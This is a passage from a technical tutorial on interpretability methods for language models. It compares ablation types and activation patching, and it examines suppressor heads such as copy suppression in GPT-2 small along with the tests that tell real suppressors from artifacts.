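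In the five models with near-perfect correlations, the mean activations were around 0.0001 or less, while those in GPT-2 XL were often far from zero. The correlations were therefore high mostly because the two methods inserted almost the same number. Kryvosheieva and colleagues also describe the mean as taken over all units in all layers, so they may have used one shared value rather than each unit's own average. If so, the experiment provides little evidence about ordinary mean ablation.

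Their control comparison changed more than you would expect from the correlations. Zero ablation of the selected units lowered accuracy by 7.61 points on average, compared with 1.68 for random units. With mean ablation the drops were 7.88 and 5.82 points, so the difference between selected and random units shrank from about 6 points to 2.

Li and Subramani studied larger components. They extracted circuits for six tasks in five models and measured how much accuracy each task lost when they ablated its own circuit or another task's. Across 180 such combinations, the losses under zero and mean ablation correlated at 0.97 for circuits of heads and MLPs. For circuits of individual neurons, the correlation was 0.80 or 0.86, depending on how they selected the neurons, and rose to 0.91–0.98 when they kept only neurons that recurred across more examples.

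Gemma-2-2B, the model with the disputed head, was one of the five models. With one of the two selection methods, an example's circuit in that model contained on average between 20 and 24 of its 26 MLPs. Removing most of a model's MLPs probably ruins its accuracy whatever replaces them, so different replacement values would easily give similar results. The disputed result concerned one head and the activation of one feature, where a modest difference between replacement values is much easier to detect.

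In *Modular Cognitive Architecture Emerges in Large Language Models*, Han, Andreas and colleagues (2026) ablated the 0.1 percent of MLP neurons most important for one task and measured the loss of accuracy on other tasks in the same domain. They repeated this with three replacement values in Qwen2.5-32B.

| Domain | Loss with values from a matched input (points) | Loss with mean ablation (points) | Loss with zero ablation (points) |
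|---|---|---|---|
| Language | 19.6 | 6.2 | 8.5 |
| Formal reasoning | 32.9 | 8.0 | 6.2 |
| Physical reasoning | 14.9 | 1.8 | 3.7 |
| Social reasoning | 5.6 | 1.9 | 1.5 |

The effect had the same direction throughout, but its size differed by up to a factor of eight. Han and colleagues expected the first column to be the largest, because a matched input has a different correct answer and its activations push the model toward that answer. They had also selected the neurons by estimating the harm this replacement would do, so a positive average loss was likely from the start.

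Gould and colleagues compared mean and resample ablation of a head in Pythia-1.4B that helps the model continue sequences such as Monday, Tuesday. Continuing sequences accounted for 27 percent of the head's total reduction in loss on ordinary text when measured with mean ablation, and 30 percent with resample ablation. This analysis leaves out any case in which ablating the head improved the prediction.

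### What predicts agreement

For a roughly linear response, the equations above give the answer directly. Subtracting one from the other leaves

$$E_{\text{zero}} - E_{\text{mean}} = w\cdot\mu_{\text{ref}}$$

so zero and mean ablation agree when the component's average output has little influence on the score. A researcher can estimate this before running either ablation by checking how far the average output alone moves the logit difference. If that is larger than the effect under study, the two methods can easily differ in sign. A gap between mean ablation and the average result of resampling points to a nonlinear response.

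A high correlation between methods does not rule out reversals. If zero ablation gives effects of 1, 2 and 3 for three heads and mean ablation gives −3, −2 and −1, the correlation is 1 even though every sign has changed. Counting the components whose effects change sign is a more direct test.

### How every method can be wrong together

Methods can agree because they share a flaw, such as a misplaced intervention in the code or a score that rewards a default answer. Zero, mean and optimal ablation all insert a constant, as did both attention patterns in the parenthesis experiment, so their agreement doesn't show what happens when the component keeps varying with the input.

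More fundamentally, every replacement breaks the component's relationship with the rest of the network. Li and Janson point out that a neuron's value can usually be calculated almost exactly from the other neurons in its layer. Nearly any internal intervention therefore produces a combination of values that has never occurred in the network, even if each value is ordinary on its own.

Suppose two heads both write +1 on true statements and −1 on false ones, and the margin for "true" is the sum of their outputs. A later component outputs 0 when the two heads' outputs are equal. When they differ, it shifts the margin away from the answer the second head favors, by twice the difference. The table shows the results for a true statement when the researcher ablates the first head.

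| Replacement value for the first head | Sum of the two heads | Push from the later component | Margin for "true" |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (+1) | +2 | 0 | +2 |
| Zero, the mean or the optimal constant (all 0) | +1 | −2 | −1 |
| Donor from the same class (+1) | +2 | 0 | +2 |
| Donor from the opposite class (−1) | 0 | −4 | −4 |

Resampling gives an average of −1, as do the other three methods, so all four show an inversion with an effect of +3. But the first head contributes only +1 to the answer. The other +2 comes from a component that reacts to a disagreement that never occurs in the intact model.

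The last row also shows how resampling can insert contradictory information. Every value it uses is real, but half of the donors here support the opposite answer from the one the second head still supports. The problem is worst when there are only two possible answers. With the John and Mary sentences, a random donor usually brings in names that are not in the current prompt, and the logit difference between "Mary" and "John" doesn't measure any direct boost to those names. For the last row, a plot of the individual draws would again show two groups, at +2 and −4.

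### Reading the pattern of signs

The table below uses the effect of an ablation, so a minus means that the behavior grew stronger. A zero means that the confidence interval excludes any effect large enough to matter, which is stricter than a lack of statistical significance. An inversion has a positive effect under every method that produces it, so identifying one requires checking separately whether the score crosses the neutral point under each method.

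| Zero | Mean | Resample | Optimal | What the pattern supports |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| − | − | − | − | The increase doesn't depend on the choice among these values. The component may oppose the behavior, unless the methods share a flaw. |
| − | 0 | 0 | 0 | The increase comes from losing the component's average output or from the unusual state that zero creates. There is no sign that its response to particular inputs opposes the behavior. |
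| − | + | + | + | The component's response to the input supports the behavior, and the increase is specific to zero ablation. |
| + | 0 or − | 0 or − | 0 or − | Either the average output supports the behavior or zeroing does damage of its own. An average over inputs without the behavior can help separate the two. The Gemma-2-2B result fits this row as far as the researcher tested it. |
| − | − | − | 0 | At least one constant leaves the behavior almost unchanged, so misleading replacement values probably caused much of the increase. |
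| Either | − | + | Either | Later layers respond nonlinearly, or the donors bring in contradictory information. The individual draws should show which inputs and donors are responsible. |

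## Patching activations between matched inputs

The ablations compared so far mostly remove information from a component. Activation patching instead replaces the component's activation with one from a prompt that differs from the test prompt in one known way. Because the researcher knows which answer that other prompt calls for, it is easier to predict whether the score should rise or fall.

### One pair of prompts, two directions

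Take the prompt "John and Mary went to the store. John gave a bottle of milk to", which calls for "Mary", and an altered version in which Mary gives the milk, which calls for "John". In every run, the score is the logit of "Mary" minus the logit of "John". Suppose it is +3 on the normal prompt and −3 on the altered one. To test a head, a researcher:

1. runs the model on both prompts and saves the head's output from each;
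2. runs the normal prompt again with the head's output from the altered prompt;
3. runs the altered prompt again with the head's output from the normal prompt.

Heimersheim and Nanda call the second step noising and the third denoising. In the first two rows below, the head adds 1 to the score on one prompt and subtracts 1 on the other.

| Situation | Noising (score starts at +3) | Denoising (score starts at −3) |
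|---|---|---|
| The head supports the correct answer | +1 | −1 |
| The head suppresses the correct answer | +5 | −5 |
| The head's output is the same on both prompts | +3 | −3 |
| The patch does general damage | +1.5 | −1.5 |
| The patch adds a push toward "John" | +2 | −4 |

Patching a suppressor moves both scores away from zero. If the unexpected increase from an ablation was only an artifact, patching should instead match the first or third row. The true/false neuron from earlier matches the first row. Zeroing it strengthened the correct answer on false statements, but swapping in the opposite class's value inverts the answer on both classes.

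General damage to the model looks like support, and Heimersheim and Nanda warn about this for denoising in particular. The altered run puts a high probability on "John", so a patch that merely breaks the model lowers the logit of "John" and raises the score. They recommend checking the two logits separately. Such damage can't look like a suppressor, because it moves scores toward zero. A constant push can, but only in one direction of patching. Someone who ran only the denoising step in the last row would see the score fall from −3 to −4 and might wrongly report a suppressor.

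Inversions need a different comparison, because noising can take the score below zero without anything unusual happening. Noising a head that contributes 2 of the 3 points will bring the score to −1. Noising moves the head to −1 on the dose scale, while mean ablation with a balanced reference set moves it only to about 0. If mean ablation inverts the answer and noising doesn't, later layers are responding nonlinearly, and the inversion is weak evidence about what the head normally contributes.

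### When the two directions disagree

Noising tests whether a component's normal activation is necessary for the behavior, and denoising tests whether it is sufficient to restore it. Heimersheim and Nanda illustrate the difference with two components, A and B, that feed a third. If the third needs both A and B, noising either one breaks the behavior, but denoising only one doesn't restore it. If either one is enough, noising only one has no effect, and denoising only one restores the behavior.

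The same logic applies to suppressors. Suppose two heads can each suppress an answer, and the altered prompt activates neither. Noising one head leaves the answer suppressed because the other is still active, but denoising either head is enough to suppress it. A null result from one method is therefore no reason to discard a suppressor found with the other.

Denoising can also make a late component seem solely responsible for a result that depends on earlier components. In an invented example from the same guide, a model completes "Nobel Peace" with "Prize". A head in the first layer copies "Nobel" to the position of "Peace", and a neuron in the second layer turns the combination into the answer. Denoising the neuron alone restores "Prize", because its saved activation already reflects the head's effect. Noising shows that the head is needed too.

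### What the altered prompt changes

Patching detects only components that respond to the difference between the two prompts. In the pair above, replacing the second "John" with "Mary" changes both the correct name and its position in the first sentence.

Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, patched activations in GPT-2 small between prompts beginning "Mary and John went to the store" and "John and Mary went to the store". John was the giver in both, so the correct answer was always "Mary". When they patched the whole residual stream at the last token after layer 8 (counting from 0), the logit difference fell by 123.6 percent on average, past the point where the model favors neither name. The model switched to "John" in 54.8 percent of cases.

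The donor prompt has the same correct answer, but it causes an inversion that reflects a real mechanism. Earlier research had found that heads in layers 7 and 8 mostly signal the position of the repeated name, and later heads use this signal to avoid that name. When the signal is patched into a sentence with the names in the other order, it steers the later heads away from "Mary". The result would have looked like an artifact if the researcher had assumed that the activation represented the name "Mary".

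A patch is worth repeating with several altered prompts. Heimersheim and Nanda suggest small changes to the prompt when looking for components and broader ones when testing a finished explanation.

### Gaussian noise, token replacement and the choice of score

Some early patching studies altered the prompt by adding Gaussian noise to the embeddings of its key tokens, the vectors that represent them before the first layer. Token replacement instead swaps the key tokens for similar ones, such as "The Eiffel Tower" for "The Colosseum", so the input is still an ordinary sentence. *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models* (Zhang and Nanda, 2023) compares the two methods on models with up to 6 billion parameters.

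The method of altering the input reversed the sign of one head's measured effect in GPT-2 small. Head 10 in the first layer normally attends from the second "John" to the first and helps signal that the name is repeated. Denoising made the head look harmful when the altered run used Gaussian noise, but not when it used token replacement. The noise had largely destroyed the head's usual attention pattern.

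Noise also disrupted later heads that copy a name to the output. On normal prompts, these heads gave the correct name 0.58 of their attention on average. With noise, they gave 0.26 to the correct name and 0.21 to the other name. Restoring the heads that guide them recovered 104 percent of the lost logit difference after token replacement, but only 49 percent after noise. Zhang and Nanda call this tentative evidence that noise puts the network in an abnormal state, and they recommend token replacement where possible.

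Their second comparison matters more for suppressors. Two heads in GPT-2 small, 10.7 and 11.10 (layer, then head), are known to suppress the correct name. After token replacement, that name had an average probability of 0.03, so patching could lower the average by at most 0.03. Patching head 11.10 lowered it by 0.022, just short of the 0.027 needed to count as detected. With three unrelated names in the altered prompt, the probability started at 0.0005, and neither head was detected using probability. The logit difference has no lower limit, and using it revealed both heads with both kinds of altered prompt.

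Zhang and Nanda tested only denoising. In noising, a probability score can hit a ceiling instead, which the logit difference also avoids.

Patching also finds different heads depending on which words the researcher changes. Changing only the second "John" missed most of the three main name-copying heads, while changing the two names in the first clause revealed all three with almost every method.

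### Patching moves a contrast, deletion removes a level

Patching and ablation can give opposite signs for the same component without either being wrong. Khemais explains why for a model in which contributions simply add up. Let c(x) be what a component adds to the score on the prompt being tested, and c(x′) what it adds on the donor prompt. Then

$$\text{change from patching} = c(x') - c(x), \qquad \text{change from deletion} = -c(x)$$

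Patching depends on the contrast between the two prompts. Deletion depends on the level on one prompt.

In the simplest case, only two components contribute to the score. Each adds −0.5 on the test prompt and +1 on the donor prompt, so the scores are −1 and +2, and the model gives opposite answers.

| Intervention on one component | Change | Score on the test prompt | Answer changes? |
|---|---|---|---|
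| None | 0 | −1 | |
| Patch from the donor prompt | +1.5 | +0.5 | Yes |
| Delete | +0.5 | −0.5 | No |

Patching either component alone changes the answer, but ablating either one alone doesn't. A researcher who used only one of these methods would therefore judge each component decisive or dispensable depending on which method they chose.

Khemais found a similar gap in a small transformer that looked up values in a list. Patching the output of the first layer's MLP changed the answer on 85 percent of test pairs. Ablating the same site by editing its weights still left 57 percent of answers correct in the format tested.

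The same equations show when the signs differ. The table gives each effect as the intact score minus the altered score, so a positive number means the component appears to support the answer. Mean ablation here uses the component's average activation across the two prompts.

| Contribution on the normal prompt | Contribution on the altered prompt | Effect of zero ablation | Effect of noising | Effect of mean ablation |
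|---|---|---|---|---|
| +1 | −1 | +1 | +2 | +1 |
| −1 | +1 | −1 | −2 | −1 |
| −1 | −1 | −1 | 0 | 0 |
| −1 | −3 | −1 | +2 | +1 |

In the third row, the component always pushes against "Mary" by the same amount. Zero ablation reveals that push but patching can't, so a null result from patching doesn't prove that the increase was an artifact. In the last row, the component pushes against "Mary" on both prompts, but less when "Mary" is correct. Calling it a "suppressor" conveys that it lowers the logit difference, but not that its response to the prompt helps the model choose the right name.

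Under this additive model, mean ablation has exactly half the effect of noising, so the two effects should have the same sign. If their signs differ, either the reference set is unbalanced or the network is responding nonlinearly. *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism* cites a finding by Vaidyanathan and colleagues that patching estimates also include interactions with other components, and that these interactions grow with the distance between the original and patched activations. Closely matched prompts keep that distance small.

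### Patching only part of a component

A researcher may want to know which part of a component's activation matters. One method patches a single direction v, of length 1, and leaves the rest of the activation unchanged:

$$a_{\text{patched}} = a + \big((a' - a)\cdot v\big)\,v$$

Patching uses the activation from a donor input to change the activation on a test input. Makelov and colleagues argue that such a patch can work through a dormant pathway, one that could affect the output but doesn't vary on normal inputs. Their simplest example is a network with three hidden units that returns its input unchanged, computing its output as twice the second unit plus the third.

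| Run | First unit | Second unit | Third unit | Output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Input 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Input 5 | 5 | 0 | 5 | 5 |
| Input 1, patched from input 5 along the first two units equally | 3 | 2 | 1 | 5 |

The patch produces the output for input 5, although the third unit, which normally carries the signal, still has its value for input 1. The first unit varies with the input but doesn't affect the output, and the second could affect the output but is 0 for every input. Patching along the sum of their directions uses the variation in the first unit to make the second nonzero, which changes the output.

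They found the same pattern in GPT-2 small, using the pairs with the names in a different order. They trained a direction to have as much effect as possible when patched, first in the MLP of layer 8 and then in the residual stream just after it.

| What they patched | Average fall in the logit difference | Predictions changed |
|---|---|---|
| The whole MLP | −8% | 0.0% |
| The trained direction in the MLP | 46.7% | 4.2% |
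| The part of that direction that affects the MLP's output | 13.5% | 0.2% |
| The trained direction in the residual stream | 140.7% | 74.8% |
| The part of that direction that the main name-copying heads read | 127.5% | 63.1% |

Patching the whole MLP slightly strengthened the correct answer, but patching one direction inside it removed nearly half of the logit difference. Most of that reduction depended on a part of the direction that does not affect the MLP's output by itself. The residual-stream direction lost little of its effect when its unread part was removed, and Makelov and colleagues accept that the model uses this direction.

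Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024), in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, reject the word "illusion". They argue that normal activations often vary along directions that the next layer ignores, so a genuine representation may include such directions. They apply the test to the small network's third unit, which everyone agrees carries the signal. Patching the whole unit from input 5 into input 1 gives 5, but patching only the part that affects the output gives 1.8, so the test would wrongly reject this unit.

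That figure depends on Wu and colleagues leaving the remaining part of the direction shorter than 1. The patching formula requires a length of 1, and rescaling to that length gives an output of 5, so the third unit passes. The misleading direction also passes, because only one direction can affect the output of a network that has a single output. The small network can't show whether this test detects a dormant pathway, though it can illustrate one.

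Wu and colleagues' objections to the experiments are stronger. They regard a direction that changes 4.2 percent of predictions as a failure to find anything, given that the model gets 91.6 percent of the task right. Makelov and colleagues had argued that several components often share a signal, so one that removes half of the logit difference matters even if the answer rarely changes. In a second experiment, on factual recall, Makelov and colleagues trained each direction on a single pair of facts and tested it on the same pair. Wu and colleagues point out that the direction may simply have memorized that pair.

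Whatever one calls it, the contrast between −8 and 46.7 percent shows that patching a trained direction can have an effect of a different sign from patching the component that contains it, so a researcher judging a reversal should report both. But a mismatch in size is not enough to dismiss the direction. *Whose Effect Is It?* (2026) notes that even the accepted residual-stream direction had a larger effect than the whole stream, at 140.7 percent against 123.6. It also notes that a one-direction patch is never longer than the difference between the two normal activations, so checking the patch's length won't reveal a dormant pathway.

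Patching a whole head avoids splitting its output in this way. It can still make that output inconsistent with the outputs of unpatched components, as in the earlier example of two heads whose outputs always match in the intact model.

### Does the activation carry the computation?

Even a clean patching result may not show what a head's activation represents. In *Necessary, Decodable, and Reversible, Yet Not Transferable*, Quirke (2026) looked for attention heads in three language models with 7 to 8 billion parameters that met three conditions: ablating the heads damaged a task, a simple readout could identify the task from their activations, and restoring those activations in the same prompt repaired the damage. Quirke then tested whether the activations could make the model perform the same computation in a different prompt.

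In Qwen2.5-7B, ablating five heads lowered the log-probability of correct answers to clock-time problems by 1.875 nats, compared with at most 0.486 on other tasks. Restoring the leading head's activation over the prompt repaired 82 percent of the damage from ablating that head. Quirke then copied that head's activation from a time-addition prompt into a time-subtraction prompt. This raised the log-probability of the answer that addition would give by 1.209 nats, but a control patch from a prompt with the same computation as the target raised it by 1.338, so the head was carrying something broader about the prompt than an instruction to add.

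A second control uses a donor prompt with the same answer as the target but a different computation. On comparison questions in Mistral-7B, patching five heads from a prompt with the opposite computation lowered the share of questions where the correct answer ranked first from 73.0 to 64.5 percent. The same-answer control lowered it from 72.5 to 60.0 percent, so the first drop is not evidence that the patch transferred the opposite computation. Patching other heads had almost no effect. One head in Llama-3-8B repaired all the damage from its ablation on questions about digits, but changed the log-probability of the donor's answer by only 0.001 when patched into a new prompt.

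None of the heads tested passed. The full set of controls covered roughly 8 of the 15 model-task combinations, and Quirke does not conclude that transferable states are absent. The method did work when the prompt left the task open. In that setting, adding a known task vector to Qwen's residual stream raised the success rate from 26.7 to 80.0 percent, but the same vector never overrode an explicit instruction to do the opposite.

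A failed transfer is evidence against a more specific description, such as "this head suppresses subtraction", but not against the reversal itself, because a head can suppress an answer in one kind of prompt without carrying a computation that works elsewhere. To support the more specific description, the patch should have a larger effect than both the same-answer and the same-computation controls.

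## Testing whether the component opposes the behavior in the intact model

Ablation and patching both measure the effects of changing the network. If a component opposes a behavior, there should also be signs of this in an unaltered run. The component's output should push the model away from the answer in question, and it should be possible to trace this effect to its weights. Among comparable inputs, the behavior should be weaker where the component is more active. Amplifying the component should weaken the behavior further. Amplification is also an intervention, but it changes the component in the opposite direction from ablation, so the two are less likely to share an artifact.

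Researchers know more about head 10.7 in GPT-2 small than about any other suppressor.

### Heads that write against the right name

The sentences about John and Mary come from a task called indirect object identification. Each sentence names two people, repeats one name as the giver, and stops just before the recipient. The right answer is the name that appeared only once. In *Interpretability in the Wild*, Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022) worked out how GPT-2 small does this. The model gives the right name a higher logit than the other name in 99.3 percent of cases, and the average difference is 3.56.

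Wang and colleagues traced most of the behavior to 26 attention heads. Three of these are the name-copying heads from the patching experiments, which they call name movers (9.6, 9.9 and 10.0). Heads 10.7 and 11.10 also attend to "Mary" but lower its logit, so the team calls them negative name movers. The team replaced each head's direct contribution to the logits with its contribution on a prompt containing three unrelated names. The logit difference fell sharply when they did this to the name movers and rose sharply when they did it to the negative name movers.

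Direct logit attribution can show what these heads write without changing the run. It measures how far a component's output moves the logits by itself, ignoring anything later components do with that output:

$$\text{attribution} = \frac{h \cdot (u_{\text{Mary}} - u_{\text{John}})}{s}$$

Here h is the component's output at the last token, and each u is the vector the network uses to compute that name's logit. The factor s is the final rescaling in the intact run. A negative attribution means the component shifts the logit difference toward "John". Computing the two logits separately distinguishes a head that lowers "Mary" by 2.5, as head 10.7 does, from one that raises "John" by 2.5, even though both have an attribution of −2.5.

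A head's output is a weighted sum over the tokens it attends to, so a researcher can also attribute it token by token. *Logit-Contribution Scoring Identifies Non-Literal Retrieval Heads* (Gema, Alex and Minervini, 2026) illustrates why attention alone is not enough to measure a head's contribution. Two heads attend to "Eiffel Tower" in a text where the right answer is "Yuki". One gives the phrase 0.30 of its attention but adds nothing to the logit of "Yuki", while the other gives it 0.08 and adds 1.3. Li and colleagues identified their sign-matching heads by attention alone, so attributing those heads' outputs to True and False would also be useful.

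Wang and colleagues also examined the weights by taking the residual stream at a name, passing it through a head's value and output matrices, and converting the result to logits. This shows what the head would write if it attended only to that name. For the name movers, that name was among the top five tokens more than 95 percent of the time. For the negative name movers, they flipped the sign of the result, and the name was then in the top five 98 percent of the time, compared with 12 percent for an average head. The negative name movers therefore lower the logits of the names they attend to in general, not just in the sentences where ablation had an unexpected effect.

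### Copy suppression

Wang and colleagues could only speculate about why a model would have such heads. McDougall, Conmy and colleagues (2024), in *Copy Suppression*, looked at what head 10.7 does in ordinary web text and found a mechanism with three steps:

1. Earlier components predict that a word already in the text will come next.
2. The head detects this prediction and attends back to the earlier occurrence of the word.
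3. The head writes against that word, lowering its logit.

For example, after "All's fair in love and", earlier layers predict "love" because it has just appeared. Head 10.7 attends to "love" and lowers its logit, which makes the right answer, "war", more probable.

The same steps explain what happens with John and Mary. The name movers copy "Mary" toward the output, and head 10.7 suppresses it as it would any copied word, without specifically favoring "John". The head lowers the right answer because, in this task, the right answer is always a copied word.

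McDougall and colleagues checked how often this happens by sampling from the 5 percent of predictions that head 10.7 affected most, which account for half of its benefit to the model. They counted a case as copy suppression if a word from the text was among the ten strongest predictions before the head acted, among the two words the head attended to most, and among the ten words whose logits it lowered most. Eighty percent of the sampled cases met all three conditions.

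The weights provide separate evidence for the second and third steps. The head's value and output matrices determine which logits change when it attends to a token. For 84.7 percent of the tokens in GPT-2's vocabulary, the token's own logit was among the ten that fell most. Many of the exceptions were function words such as "of" and "the", which a model has little reason to copy just because they appeared earlier.

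The query and key matrices determine where the head attends. McDougall and colleagues used the output vector of a predicted token as the query and compared it with every token in the vocabulary as a key. In 95.7 percent of cases, the best match was the same token. GPT-2 uses one matrix for both reading and predicting tokens, so the head might just match similar vectors. To check, they used the tokens' input representations on both sides and found much weaker matches. The head therefore responds to what the model is predicting, as the second step requires.

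These weight tests need no replacement value or reference distribution, so they are useful when an ablation result is in doubt. But they simplify the head's real inputs, which mix information from many tokens. On real text, when the head gave a token more than 10 percent of its attention, that token was among the ten most suppressed in 78.2 percent of cases.

### An ablation that keeps only the mechanism

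McDougall and colleagues then asked how much of the head's effect this mechanism explains. They removed everything the head does except copy suppression, in two parts:

- They kept the head's output from only the 5 percent of earlier tokens that the model was predicting most strongly, and replaced the rest with averages.
- From each remaining token, they kept only the part of the output that lowers that token's own logit.

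They compared the result with an ordinary mean ablation of the head's direct effect on the logits. D is the average KL divergence, a measure of how far the altered model's predictions are from the intact model's:

$$\text{effect explained} = 1 - \frac{D_{\text{mechanism only}}}{D_{\text{mean ablation}}}$$

The result was 76.9 percent. Restricting only which tokens the head reads from gave 95.2 percent, and restricting only what it writes gave 81.1 percent.

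This design is less vulnerable to artifacts than an ordinary ablation, because an off-distribution activation that disturbed the model would move its predictions away from the intact model's and lower the percentage. But the denominator depends on mean ablation, so the percentage would be too high if mean ablation did extra damage of its own.

The figure also depends on the measure. Copy suppression explains only 45 percent of the effect when the effect is measured by the size of the change in the loss on each token. Many other late heads also kept more than half of their effect when restricted in the same two ways, although none scored as high as head 10.7. A score of 50 or 60 percent on this test would therefore be poor evidence that a head is a copy suppressor. The case for head 10.7 is strong because its weights and the examples from web text are also evidence of copy suppression.

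### Why training would produce a suppressor

Language models are trained to minimize a loss that heavily penalizes confident mistakes. If earlier components make the model too confident in copied tokens, a later head can lower the average loss by opposing them, even though this also makes the model less confident whenever copying is correct.

Suppose a model is choosing between a copied word and one alternative, and the copied word is right 70 percent of the time. Earlier components give the copied word a lead of 3 logits, which corresponds to a probability of 95 percent. A suppressor that subtracts 2.15 logits lowers that probability to 70 percent, which matches how often the copied word is right.

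| Inputs | Loss with the suppressor | Loss without it | Removing the suppressor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copying is right (70%) | 0.36 | 0.05 | Helps |
| Copying is wrong (30%) | 1.20 | 3.05 | Hurts |
| All inputs | 0.61 | 0.95 | Hurts |

A researcher who tests only the first row would find that removing the head improves the model. Indirect object identification tests only that row, because the right answer is always a name that appears earlier in the sentence. On ordinary web text, however, removing the direct effect of head 10.7 raised GPT-2's average loss by 0.0102, and removing its indirect effects raised it by 0.0016.

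The sign of a component's effect therefore depends on the inputs. Head 10.7 helps on average, but McDougall and colleagues found that it made almost as many predictions worse as it improved. Such mixed effects are common among late heads in GPT-2 small. Most heads in the last three layers have a harmful direct effect on more than a quarter of predictions, and heads 8.10 and 9.5 have one on most predictions but still help on average. An unexpected increase on a narrow task therefore doesn't mean that the model would be better off without the component.

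Removing the direct effect of head 10.7 also turns GPT-2 from slightly overconfident to slightly underconfident. This fits the example above, but McDougall and colleagues caution that the calibration benefit may be a side effect. They don't know why the head forms, and another of their theories is that it forms to correct early, naive copying.

Evidence from training bears on that theory. Dahiya and Blondin (2026), in *Copying Before Suppression*, studied Pythia models that go through an early stage of preferring the repeated name. At step 2,000, the model with 160 million parameters chose the right name only 31.7 percent of the time. Heads that copy the repeated name were already active, and replacing their outputs with averages improved the logit difference by 0.804. The head that later suppresses the repeated name was almost inactive:

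| Training step | Attention to the repeated name | Direct contribution to that name's logit |
|---|---|---|
| 2,000 | 0.009 | −0.03 |
| 3,000 | 0.849 | −1.34 |
| 143,000 (end) | 0.934 | −6.22 |

When Dahiya and Blondin put this head's final weights into the model from step 2,000, the average logit difference rose from −0.753 to +0.849. Copying developed before suppression, as the theory predicts, though they can't say whether the copying caused the suppression to develop.

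This head lowers the wrong name's logit, so it supports the right answer, and ablating it in the fully trained model reduces the logit difference by 2.66. Calling a head a "suppressor" is incomplete without saying what it suppresses. The sign of the effect can also depend on the stage of training at which the model is tested. Replacing the residual stream at the second mention of the repeated name increased the logit difference by 0.953 at step 2,000 and reduced it by 4.123 at the end of training.

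A conflict between tasks can also produce a head whose removal improves performance on one of them. In *Can Capability Enhancement be Localized?*, Nguyen, Bair and Kolter (2026) prove this for a small attention model with three heads. The model learns two tasks that share an input feature. It should ignore the feature in task A and multiply it by *a* in task B. The model can't distinguish the two tasks, so the best compromise is to multiply by *a*/2, which gives both tasks an average squared error of *a*²/4.

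Gradient descent from small random weights concentrates each feature in one head. With probability 4/9, the shared feature ends up in a head that carries neither task's other feature. Removing that head lowers the error on task A to 0 and raises the error on task B to a². With a = 2, the error on task A falls from 1 to 0, and the error on task B rises from 1 to 4. The ablation helps task A even though training found the best joint solution and the head is not an artifact. The proof covers a highly simplified network, and Nguyen and colleagues do not claim that it explains results in real language models.

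### Is the behavior weaker when the component is more active?

This test needs only the intact model, but copy suppression shows how it can mislead. Head 10.7 becomes more active when earlier layers predict a copied word more strongly. Suppose it always cancels a quarter of their support for that word:

| Support from earlier layers | Head's contribution | Final support |
|---|---|---|
| +1 | −0.25 | +0.75 |
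| +2 | −0.5 | +1.5 |
| +4 | −1 | +3 |

The test has to compare inputs with the same support for copying before the head acts. A simple correlation would suggest that the head promotes copying, because copying is strongest where the head is most active. If two inputs both start at +4, and the head contributes −1 on one and −2 on the other, the final support should be lower on the second.

To measure the earlier support, one can convert the residual stream just before the component into logits, as McDougall and colleagues did to see what the model was predicting before head 10.7 acted. An association that remains after accounting for this support doesn't prove that the component opposes the behavior, since other late components may become active on the same inputs.

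### Amplifying the component

The amplification test multiplies a component's output, or its attention to a chosen token, by a factor α above 1. If the component suppresses a behavior, the behavior should weaken as α rises from 1 and strengthen as α falls below 1.

*Tracing Facts or just Copies?* (Campregher, Chen and colleagues, 2025) used this test to reconcile three studies of how models handle prompts that contradict facts learned in training. A typical prompt begins with the word "Redefine", states that Australia's official language is Indonesian, and then repeats that sentence without its last word. The model can copy "Indonesian" or recall "English". Ortu and colleagues found that heads 10.7 and 11.10 in GPT-2 favor the factual answer, and proposed that they do so by suppressing the false one. McDougall and colleagues' account implies that these heads suppress copied words whether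 or not they are true. In the third study, Yu, Merullo and Pavlick strengthened a fact-supporting head in Pythia-1.4B, but the model never gave the factual answer more than 20 percent of the time.

Campregher and colleagues first repeated the amplification by multiplying the two heads' attention to the false answer. The table shows how often GPT-2 gave the factual answer on 10,000 prompts.

| α | Correct facts |
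|---|---|
| 0 | 65 |
| 1 (intact) | 412 |
| 2 | 1,377 |
| 5 | 5,032 |
| 10 | 5,274 |
| 100 | 70 |

Removing the attention made the model give the fact less often, and doubling it made the model give the fact more often. When Campregher and colleagues amplified random heads in the same layers, the model mostly kept copying the false answer at values of α up to 10.

Both accounts predict the results in this table, so the deciding experiment used prompts that stated the truth. If the heads suppress only false answers, amplifying them should do little harm on these prompts. Instead, the models gave the fact less often as α increased. The share of factual answers was below 90 percent at α = 5 in GPT-2, and below 70 percent at α = 10 in both GPT-2 and Pythia-6.9B. The heads suppress copying in general, so strengthening them can inhibit correct facts.

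The gains on the original prompts also overstate how much the heads help the model recall facts. In 62 percent of GPT-2's prompts, the subject's name contained the correct answer. At α = 10, the model gave the correct answer on 71 percent of those prompts, but on only 23 percent of the others. On 45 percent of the others, it gave neither the correct answer nor the false one.

High values of α also create off-distribution activations. For example, multiplying an attention weight of 0.3 by 10 gives a weight of 3, which the head could never produce. At α = 100, the model rarely gave the fact at all. As with a gradual ablation, small steps such as α = 0.9 and 1.1 are the most informative, with random heads as a comparison.

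Campregher and colleagues also found heads whose direction of effect depends on the subject matter. In Pythia-6.9B, heads 18.10 and 24.5 favored the false answer in some categories, such as locations or organizations, and the true answer in others. Their average contributions over all prompts were 0.00 and 0.03 logits, although head 24.5's contribution had a standard deviation of 0.78 across prompts. A researcher looking only at the overall averages would have dismissed both heads.

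### Opposing components in larger models

Merullo, Eickhoff and Pavlick (2023), in *Circuit Component Reuse Across Tasks in Transformer Language Models*, reproduced the indirect-object circuit in a larger GPT-2. McDougall and colleagues found copy-suppressing heads in several model families, including Llama-2 7B and 13B, but those in Llama-2 were much weaker. On the indirect-object task, Llama-2's heads no longer divided clearly into those that support the right name and those that oppose it. McDougall and colleagues suggest that models with more heads spread the behavior among them. If so, ablating one head in a large model should usually produce a smaller reversal.

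*How Do LLMs Change Predictions Under Negation?* (2026) finds opposing components in another task. It examines heads in Gemma 3 12B that lower the probability of the original answer when a question contains a negation. Across 1,540 pairs of questions, undoing negation's effect on how one head reads the answer tokens raised the original answer's log-probability by 0.129 nats. In Gemma 3 4B, restoring five selected heads moved the preference between the two answers 29.5 percent of the way back, compared with 12.0 percent for random heads. *How Language Models Process Negation* (2026) reports that attention layers more often build a representation of the negated answer than suppress the original one.

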